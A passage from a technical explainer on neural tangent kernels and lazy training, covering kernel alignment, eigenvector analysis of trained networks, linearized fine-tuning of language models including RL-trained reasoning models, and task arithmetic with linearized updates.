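The network also had the best exponent on a second task, deciding whether a digit from a photographed house number was odd or even, with 0.28 compared with 0.22 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.19 for the initial empirical kernel. On dogs and horses, networks with first-layer widths of 16 and 1,024 had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279. Removing momentum, using the full dataset for each step or training to convergence left the exponent between 0.29 and 0.31.

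The learning rate mattered more. Tripling it raised the exponent to 0.333, and cutting it tenfold lowered it to 0.262. With a rate 1,000 times smaller, the exponent was 0.204, between those of the two initial kernels. Much of the network's advantage in scaling therefore depended on a practical learning rate. On a synthetic task where the label was the product of two hidden signs, the network still beat both kernels at rates low enough to approximate gradient flow, although higher rates did better. Vyas and colleagues lacked the resources to check whether the difference in exponents persists on images in the gradient-flow limit.

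They also varied the width with 4,000 training examples. As the width grew, the initial empirical kernel's performance kept improving towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The network's performance improved at first, then declined towards the same limit as the network became lazier.

Vyas and colleagues studied two-class problems with small images, where kernel calculations are feasible at large sample sizes. They do not claim that the ordering is the same for every dataset and architecture.

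### Does the kernel slow down early?

Results from Fort and colleagues and from Long suggested that the kernel improves rapidly in the first few epochs and then enters a distinct, slower phase. Vyas and colleagues disputed this using a graph with different axes. They trained a network on 64,000 examples, extracted its kernel at many points in training, refitted each kernel on the full training set, and plotted test error against training time with both axes logarithmic.

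For about the first 140 steps, or half an epoch, the kernel hardly improved and the network behaved like its initial linear model. After that, the kernel's error fell along a roughly straight line, with no bend that might mark the start of a slower phase, until the network's training error dropped below 5% at epoch 32.

A power law looks like a sudden slowdown on ordinary axes. Suppose the error halves each time the training time increases eightfold. It halves between epochs 1 and 8, and again between epochs 8 and 64. The first halving takes 7 epochs and the second takes 56, so on ordinary axes the curve appears to drop and then flatten. On logarithmic axes, the two halvings cover equal distances.

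Vyas and colleagues say that their measurements are compatible with the earlier ones. Improvement per epoch does slow down, but gradually, which is not evidence of a separate phase. Their plot shows only the error of the refitted kernel, so it doesn't test the other changes that Fort and colleagues found in the first few epochs, such as the disappearing barrier between copies of a network.

### Growing alignment with the labels

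Kernel–target alignment measures how similar a kernel is to the class labels, and it takes less computation than refitting. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020) reports that, for several architectures on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a few directions of the tangent kernel became much stronger than the rest early in training. The kernel's alignment with the labels also increased.

In *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Canatar and Pehlevan (2022) found the same rise in a network with four hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 10,000 MNIST digits. They attribute most of it to the last hidden layer, whose activations collapse towards about as many directions as there are classes.

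The learning rate affects alignment through the stability limit of gradient descent. The largest kernel eigenvalue often rises until training is about to become unstable, then oscillates around that level. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found that alignment grew fastest while this eigenvalue was falling. In a fully connected network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10, alignment rose by 0.029 over six steps while the eigenvalue fell, then dropped by 0.021 over the next fifteen while the eigenvalue rose. The same pattern appeared in a vision transformer and VGG-11. Higher learning rates also gave higher final alignment in a small BERT language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews.

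A two-layer linear network shows how the two changes can be linked. After an early phase, its kernel table is approximately

K = c²XXᵀ + vvᵀ,

where the rows of X are the training inputs, c is the size of the output weights, and the network's outputs are cv. Once the outputs are close to the labels y, v is about y/c, and the second term becomes yyᵀ/c². If an oscillation reduces c, the first term shrinks and the second grows. When the first term dominates the largest eigenvalue, that eigenvalue falls while the kernel becomes more aligned with the labels.

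Jiang and colleagues measured this alignment on training labels, so the alignment alone doesn't show a better inductive bias. In one of their tests, raising the learning rate from 0.8 to 1.2 lowered the test loss only from 1.211 to 1.199 after a comparable amount of training.

Canatar and Pehlevan found that a network can have high kernel alignment on its training images and still have relatively low test accuracy. They trained 36 residual networks on CIFAR-10, all of which fitted more than 95% of their training images, and measured the alignment of each hidden layer's own kernel. One network had almost perfect alignment in its last two layers on the training images but a test accuracy of only 75.2%, compared with 94.7% for the best network. Across all 36 networks, the correlation between last-layer alignment and test accuracy was 0.53 for alignment measured on training images and 0.85 for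 alignment measured on test images. Averaging the test-image alignment over all layers raised the correlation to 0.92.

In the polynomial experiments by Atanasov and colleagues, kernel alignment on test data increased with both feature learning and the number of training examples. An increase on test data is better evidence that the kernel changed in a useful way than an increase in alignment with the training labels.

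### Reading the eigenvectors

Alignment compares a kernel with the final labels, but the kernel's eigenvectors can also show which intermediate patterns the features contain. Each eigenvector assigns one number to each example, so we can compare it directly with a known property of those examples. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) does this for trained networks, beginning with a two-layer network that adds two numbers, a and b, modulo 29.

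The trained network solves this task with waves such as cos(2πka/29), where k is a whole number. Its kernel had two groups of 56 strong eigenvectors. The first group almost completely contained the waves that depend on a, with an overlap of 27.54 out of a possible 28, and also contained those that depend on b. The second group contained waves in a + b and a − b. Its overlap with the a + b waves was 26.53 out of 28, compared with about 1.8 for random vectors.

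Only the second group, the waves in a + b, required training. Each input marks the values of a and b in separate lists of zeros and ones, so two inputs have a nonzero inner product only if they share a or b. This gives the initial kernel strong waves in a and b separately. But the answer depends on a + b, and a wave in a + b is uncorrelated with every function of a alone or b alone. The kernel's overlap with the waves in a + b was small at first and grew fastest around when the network began to generalize.

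*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* suggests why such growth can continue after the network classifies all its training examples correctly. In this 2026 work, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues show that weight decay leaves part of the labels unfitted. For a fixed kernel, the ridge formula above leaves the fraction

λL/(Λ + λL)

of the labels along an eigenvector with eigenvalue Λ. If λL = 0.01, this is about 1% for Λ = 1 but 50% for Λ = 0.01. The remaining error keeps changing the kernel and can strengthen the weak patterns that the task requires. In their modular addition experiments, the relevant waves continued to emerge in the kernel after training accuracy had levelled off.

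Lin also examined a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. The network uses only a few wave frequencies, which vary with the random seed. In a run with two frequencies, the leading eigenvectors for the output layer contained the matching waves in a + b almost exactly, with an overlap of 3.97 out of 4.

The final test used Gemma-3-270M, a pretrained language model, and 1,024 short passages of children's stories. Lin computed 25 leading eigenvectors for one weight matrix in each of the model's 18 layers and compared them with grammatical properties of the next word, such as whether it was a noun. For each property, Lin chose the best eigenvector on half of the passages and scored it on the other half. The score is the probability that a passage with the property ranks above one without it, so chance is 0.5.

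The best eigenvector scored 0.994 for nouns and 0.758 for determiners such as "the". The leading principal components of the model's activations scored 0.964 and 0.717. The eigenvectors did better on all 14 properties except third-person forms.

These results show that a trained kernel can give large eigenvalues to patterns that people recognize and, in modular addition, to the patterns the network uses to compute its answer. The results are correlations. Lin did not intervene on the eigenvectors to see whether the language model's behaviour changed, and did not fit a predictor on the kernels and measure its error on new inputs. A kernel could have a clear eigenvector for nouns and still need many examples for a task that depends on word meaning, if the task's target lies mostly along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues.

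## Fine-tuning pretrained models: lazy training on learned features

Language models are usually pretrained on a very large body of text and then fine-tuned, which adjusts their weights for a narrower task, often with far fewer examples. To check whether fine-tuning is lazy, we linearize the model around its pretrained weights θ₀ instead of random ones.

If this linearization stays accurate, fine-tuning is linear in the parameters and nonlinear in the inputs, as in ordinary lazy training. But the starting function and the kernel both come from pretraining, so the kernel is an after-kernel. A model can learn its features in pretraining and then fine-tune lazily, with the inductive bias of those features. Its features changed before the second task began, so the objection that a frozen initial kernel can't explain transfer learning does not apply to it.

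### When fine-tuning follows a kernel

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked why fine-tuning a model with at least 100 million weights on a couple of dozen examples does not overfit. Lazy training may explain this, because it makes the smallest change to the weights that fits the new labels, and related texts may already be similar under the pretrained kernel.

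Across 14 language tasks, they found that fine-tuning often followed a kernel when a prompt turned the task into predicting a missing word. To classify film reviews this way, we add "It was" and a blank to the end of each review, then compare the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" in the blank. Without a prompt, we would attach a new output layer with untrained weights. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) points out that the prompt has to be meaningful, and that fine-tuning departed from its linearization in some of these experiments.

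Chizat and colleagues' criterion implies that a small initial error favours lazy training, which suggests why the prompt matters. A pretrained model that already tends to predict "terrible" after a bad review starts with a small error, but a meaningless prompt removes this advantage.

Practitioners often fine-tune with Adam, so Malladi and colleagues extended the kernel theory to that optimizer. Because Adam rescales each gradient, its first steps move every parameter by about the same amount. After a first step on a single training example xⱼ, the prediction at x has therefore changed in proportion to

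∇f(x)·sign(∇f(xⱼ))

instead of ∇f(x)·∇f(xⱼ), where "sign" replaces each slope with 1 or −1.

The kernel view also helps to explain why training a small part of a model can work nearly as well as training all of it. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains an added product BA of two thin matrices. For a 768-by-768 matrix and a rank of 8, that means 12,288 trainable numbers instead of 589,824. Let a be the vector that enters the layer, and let g be the slope of the model's output with respect to the vector that leaves it. For two inputs, training W itself gives the kernel (g·g′)(a·a′). LoRA usually starts with B at zero and A at random values, which gives

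(g·g′)(Aa·Aa′).

A suitably scaled random matrix A roughly preserves inner products, and the approximation improves with rank. The two kernels are then similar, and so are the functions learned with them. Malladi and colleagues proved a bound on the difference between the kernels.

### A penalty that keeps fine-tuning near its linearization

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues encourage lazy fine-tuning by adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the training loss. The penalty works like weight decay, but pulls the weights towards their pretrained values θ₀ instead of zero. They apply it only when its pull does not raise the training error.

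Let E be the size of the initial error, and let L be the most that the outputs can change per unit of movement in the weights. Under gradient flow with squared loss, the error pushes the weights away from θ₀ at a speed of at most 2LE. The penalty pulls them back at a speed of λ times their distance from θ₀. Together these give

‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ 2LE(1 − e^(−λt))/λ.

Without a penalty, the right-hand side becomes 2LEt, which grows for as long as training continues. With one, it never exceeds 2LE/λ.

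A second theorem bounds the difference between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and those of its linearization. If M is the most that the gradient ∇f can change per unit of movement in the weights, this difference is at most

2L²E(4ME/λ + 1)(t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ).

As λ goes to zero, this bound becomes 4L²ME²t². With the penalty, it eventually grows in proportion to t rather than t². If L, M and E are all 1, the bound at t = 10 is 400 without a penalty, 90 with λ = 1 and about 28 with λ = 10. It stays above 20 however large λ is, because the theorem compares the penalized model with a linearized model trained without the penalty.

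The bound is too loose to guarantee a close match over a long training run. Neither model's error rises above E, so their outputs differ by at most 2E, which is 2 in this example. The theorem gives a smaller bound only for short training times. The theorem also requires an explicit penalty, and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues leave open how close ordinary fine-tuning stays to its linearization.

### What the penalty did to RoBERTa

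Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested the penalty on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it with LoRA, cross-entropy loss and AdamW, although their theorems assume squared loss and gradient descent. The two tasks were to classify whether a film review is positive (SST-2) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). In the table, "distance" is ‖θ − θ₀‖. "Divergence" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions and those of its linearization, which is zero when the two agree exactly.

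| Penalty λ | SST-2 distance | SST-2 divergence | SST-2 accuracy | CoLA distance | CoLA divergence | CoLA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6% | 0.96 | 0.21 | 79.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 0.58 | 92.4% | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.2% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 92.8% | 0.61 | 0.18 | 80.2% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 91.5% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 80.4% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 91.2% | 0.35 | 0.14 | 79.6% |
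| 50 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3% | 0.28 | 0.11 | 74.6% |

A stronger penalty always kept the weights closer to their pretrained values, but the divergence did not fall steadily. On SST-2, a penalty of 0.1 cut the distance by more than a third and slightly raised the divergence. On CoLA, the divergence rose between penalties of 0.1 and 5. Each figure comes from one snapshot of training, so some of these reversals may be noise. Still, the results show that distance from the pretrained weights is an unreliable measure of how well the linearization works.

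Even under the strongest penalty, the fine-tuned and linearized models made noticeably different predictions on SST-2. If the fine-tuned model is certain of an answer, a divergence of 0.54 means that the linearized model gives that answer a probability of e^(−0.54), or 58%, and a divergence of 0.32 means a probability of 73%. The strongest penalty also lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on SST-2 and 5.1 points on CoLA, while penalties up to 10 had little effect on accuracy.

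If fine-tuning is lazy, the pretrained model's kernel should help predict the result before training starts. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed the kernel on 32 examples and divided its largest eigenvalue by its smallest, after adding a small constant to both. For one choice of attention weights, this ratio was 9.6 on IMDb film reviews, 39 on Yelp reviews, 451 on SST-2 and 2,320 on CoLA. Accuracy after fine-tuning fell as the ratio rose, from 89.5% on IMDb to 73.3% on CoLA.

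The ratio was less useful for choosing which weights to train. Across four choices on Yelp, it ranged from 39 to 4,167, while accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%. The ratio does not use the labels, but a kernel's error depends on which of its eigenfunctions make up the target. The agreement across four datasets could also reflect other differences in how difficult the datasets are.

### Reasoning models after reinforcement learning

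Many language models learn to solve math and programming problems through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to reproduce solutions written in advance.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, compared released models of both kinds with their linearizations. They put the actual change in each model's weights into the first-order formula and measured how far the resulting predictions diverged from the model's real ones, without training any linearized models. GRPO and DAPO in the table are reinforcement learning algorithms.

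| Fine-tuned model | Starting model | Weights unchanged | Divergence | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Qwen3-8B-Base | 69.5% | 17.95 | supervised, on math and code |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 2.8% | 12.73 | supervised, on mixed data |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.5% | 0.125 | GRPO on code |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 53.8% | 0.06 | GRPO on math |
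| Polaris-4B | Qwen3-4B | 79.3% | 0.052 | DAPO on math |
| GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | 79.9% | 0.042 | GRPO on math |

The linearizations closely matched the models trained by reinforcement learning but failed completely for the supervised ones. The probabilities of individual tokens (words or parts of words) followed the same pattern, with little or no correlation between a supervised model and its linearization.

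Nguyen and colleagues checked in two further ways whether the features had moved. First, they found the main directions of variation in each layer's activations before and after training, then measured the angles between them and the change in their strength. Both changes were considerably smaller after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Second, they computed the relative change in individual entries of the empirical tangent kernel, using 256 examples and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. These changes were close to zero after reinforcement learning, but much larger and more varied after supervised fine-tuning.

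### Training method or distance travelled?

These comparisons do not show that reinforcement learning itself causes laziness. In the table, only Qwen3-8B-Base is the starting point for both a supervised model and one trained by reinforcement learning. Those two models learned from different data, since only one of the training sets included code.

The comparison also does not control for how far the weights moved. The first term that a linearization omits grows with the square of that distance. If supervised training moved the weights ten times as far in the same direction, this term would be 100 times as large, whatever the training objective. The share of unchanged weights is a poor measure of this distance. Klear-Reasoner left 69.5% of its weights unchanged, more than DeepScaleR did, and still had the largest divergence in the table.

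A better test would fine-tune one model with both methods on the same problems, then compare the results at equal distances from θ₀. It would also measure how much each model's predictions changed from the starting model's. A divergence of 0.05 from the linearization shows a good fit if training changed the predictions by 1, but if training changed them by only 0.05, the starting model would approximate the fine-tuned model equally well.

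The RoBERTa results show that supervised fine-tuning does not always depart so far from its linearization. Those divergences are not directly comparable with the ones for reasoning models, because RoBERTa predicted one of two labels, while the reasoning models predict tokens from their whole vocabulary. But differences between the tasks may explain the findings. Classifying a sentence with LoRA may need only a small change to a model that already represents the sentence's meaning, while learning to reproduce long written solutions may need a much larger one. Reinforcement learning may also need only a small change, because it trains on solutions that the model itself produced.

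Kowsher and Chen (2026) give further evidence in *Where You Backpropagate Matters* that supervised fine-tuning of a large model can be close to lazy. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, computing gradients through only some of the tokens in each text to save memory. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the average relative change stayed below 1.1% in every group of weights, even when they computed gradients through all the tokens. The weights that determine which tokens attend to each other changed by 0.2% to 0.5%, and the attention weights that carry content changed by 0.9% to 1.1%.

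They also measured kernel alignment, here the cosine similarity between the kernel tables before and after fine-tuning. It was between 0.95 and 0.99 on BoolQ, and between 0.92 and 0.97 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. On ARC-Challenge, almost all the change came in the first of four passes through the data. Fine-tuning with the same number of trainable positions raised accuracy on this task from 44.5% to 76.4%. A model can therefore improve greatly while its kernel changes little, as expected from lazy training on suitable features.

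However, the kernels in this test compare hidden activations at single token positions, so they resemble conjugate kernels more than tangent kernels. The alignment measure can also stay high when the kernels change substantially. For example, if every entry of two tables is either 90 or 110, in unrelated patterns, their alignment is still about 0.99 because the shared average of 100 dominates. Kowsher and Chen found that a few directions dominated their position-wise kernels, so alignment could stay high despite changes in weaker directions that matter for the task. They say their measurements do not establish exact laziness, and they use the kernel theory as a guide to design.

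### Easy problems, hard problems and longer training

If a model fine-tunes lazily, it should learn quickly when the new labels align with its pretrained kernel and slowly when they do not. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with an MNIST classifier pretrained on many more examples of some digits than others. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. The more uneven the pretraining data, the worse the kernel aligned with the labels of the rare digits, and the longer the network took to learn those digits.

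For language models, they measured pass@k, the probability of at least one correct answer in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@128 of 72% on that problem. A model's average accuracy can rise while its pass@k falls if it improves on problems it already solves and loses rare successes on others.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on parts of MATH, a set of math problems, grouped by how often an already fine-tuned model solved them. Training raised accuracy on the easy groups and barely changed it on the hard ones. Yet on a test set of olympiad problems, pass@128 rose from 68.8% to 69.9% after training on hard problems and fell to 66.4% after training on easy ones. On two other test sets, pass@128 changed by −0.9 and +0.2 points after training on hard problems, and by −4.7 and −1.8 points after training on easy ones. These figures come from single runs. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct,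 training on hard problems gave better results than training on all problems, but left pass@128 below the original model's on two of the three test sets.

Slow progress on hard problems could also come from a lack of learning signal, rather than from laziness. GRPO compares 16 attempts at each problem and gets no learning signal if all 16 fail. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, this happens 85% of the time. Even a network that learns features freely would progress slowly with so little signal. Nguyen and colleagues found smaller gradients on harder problems, which fits either explanation.

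When training on the hard problems continued from 512 to 2,048 steps, the linearization began to break down. At the same time, pass@128 rose steadily on problems that the original model had never solved, but fell overall because the model forgot how to solve easier ones. The experiment does not show that feature learning caused either change, since the model also trained for four times as many steps on a narrow set of problems.

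### How pretraining shapes the bias of fine-tuning

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, work out when a model should reuse its pretrained features and when it should change them. They study a diagonal linear network, which is linear in its inputs but not in its parameters, because each coefficient βᵢ comes from products of hidden weights and output weights. After pretraining, they keep the hidden weights, reset the output weights to a fixed size, and start fine-tuning from an output of zero.

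Among the perfect fits to the new data, the network learns the one that minimizes a penalty, which depends on the pretrained coefficients pᵢ and the sizes of the weights. This penalty has three simple limits.

| Penalty | Effect on fine-tuning | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Σ βᵢ²/\|pᵢ\| | reuses pretrained features with little change | small starting weights, with the hidden layer larger than the output layer |
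| Σ \|βᵢ\| | favours few features, regardless of pretraining | output layer much larger than the hidden layer before pretraining, then reset to nearly zero |
| Σ βᵢ² | spreads the fit over many features, regardless of pretraining | very large starting weights, or large output weights after the reset |

The first limit, lazy training on learned features, gives the same fit as regression with the fixed kernel Σ |pᵢ|xᵢx′ᵢ, in which pretraining has set the strength of each feature.

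In the earlier example with input (2, 1) and label 2, ordinary lazy training learns (0.8, 0.4). If the pretrained coefficients are (1, 16), the first penalty gives (0.2, 1.6) instead. Pretraining helps here if the new task depends mainly on the second input. But if the true coefficients are (1, 0), it raises the squared error in the coefficients from 0.2 to 3.2.

No choice of weights gives the full preference for both reusing pretrained features and using few features. Intermediate choices give some of each preference, and the best one depends on the new task. Strong reuse of pretrained features works well when the new task uses all of them. When the task uses only a tenth of them, a smaller hidden layer relative to the output layer gives lower error because fine-tuning can then select among them. The same setting can help after pretraining on too little data, since fine-tuning can correct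 imperfectly learned features.

The error formula relies on the replica method, and Anguita and colleagues checked it against simulations. They also pretrained residual networks on 98 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned them on the other two, repeating this for 50 random choices of classes. Starting the earlier layers with unusually small weights improved accuracy after fine-tuning, although individual settings did not always rank consistently. The last hidden representation had fewer dimensions after fine-tuning but stayed largely within the pretrained directions. A moderate change in features can therefore refine what pretraining learned without discarding it.

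### Adding and subtracting fine-tuned tasks

Linearization can also be a useful design choice. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights from their pretrained values θ₀ to θ, an update of τ = θ − θ₀. In task arithmetic, researchers add the updates from several tasks to θ₀ to get one model that handles all the tasks, or subtract an update to remove an ability.

In an ordinary network, the effects of two updates do not add up. For example, if the model is f = w₁w₂ and both weights start at 1, raising either weight to 2 raises the output from 1 to 2. Applying both updates raises it to 4, while the linearized model gives 3, the starting value plus the two separate changes.

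Even when the effects of task updates add exactly, an update τ trained on one task can still change outputs on another. To avoid this interference, the change at input x, ∇f(x; θ₀)·τ, should be close to zero when x belongs to a different task. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) calls this property weight disentanglement and finds that it emerges during pretraining. Linearized fine-tuning strengthened it in vision-language models. The paper links disentanglement to kernel eigenfunctions concentrated on particular regions of the input space, since training along such an eigenfunction changes the output mainly in that region.

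*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) penalizes the average of ‖∇f(x; θ₀)·τ‖² over inputs from other tasks. This average depends on those inputs only through a matrix of gradient products. The method precomputes a compact approximation of this matrix, so fine-tuning on one task does not require data from the others.

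They combined updates for eight image classification tasks, using three versions of CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text. The table gives average accuracy in percent. For the rescaled rows, they multiplied the updates by a factor chosen on validation data.

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 48.4 | 55.4 | 65.0 |
| Separate fine-tuned model for each task | 90.9 | 92.4 | 93.8 |
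| Sum of ordinary updates | 32.0 | 27.4 | 45.3 |
| Sum of ordinary updates, rescaled | 73.5 | 77.0 | 84.5 |
| Sum of linearized updates | 76.7 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Sum of linearized updates, rescaled | 78.8 | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| Sum of linearized updates with the penalty | 85.8 | 88.3 | 91.6 |

Simply adding the ordinary updates gave a worse model than no fine-tuning, while adding the linearized ones worked well. Linearization also helped remove a task. With ViT-B/32, subtracting an ordinary update lowered accuracy on the unwanted task to 20.4%, compared with 9.3% for a linearized update and 3.4% with the penalty. In each case the model kept at least 95% of its original ImageNet accuracy.

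Linearized models are somewhat less accurate on single tasks. We estimate from the scores relative to single-task models that linearized ViT-B/32 models averaged about 88% on their own tasks, roughly three points below ordinary fine-tuning. The advantage when combining tasks was smaller for language. On six tasks with the T5-base language model, rescaled sums reached 75.7% with ordinary updates, 76.9% with linearized ones and 78.7% with the penalty, compared with 85.9% for separate models.

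A linearization can be accurate for each task's update and still fail for their sum, so the failure of the plain sums does not prove that each ordinary update was outside the lazy regime. If eight updates have equal length and point in unrelated directions, their sum is about 2.8 times as long as any one of them, and the second-order error is about eight times as large.
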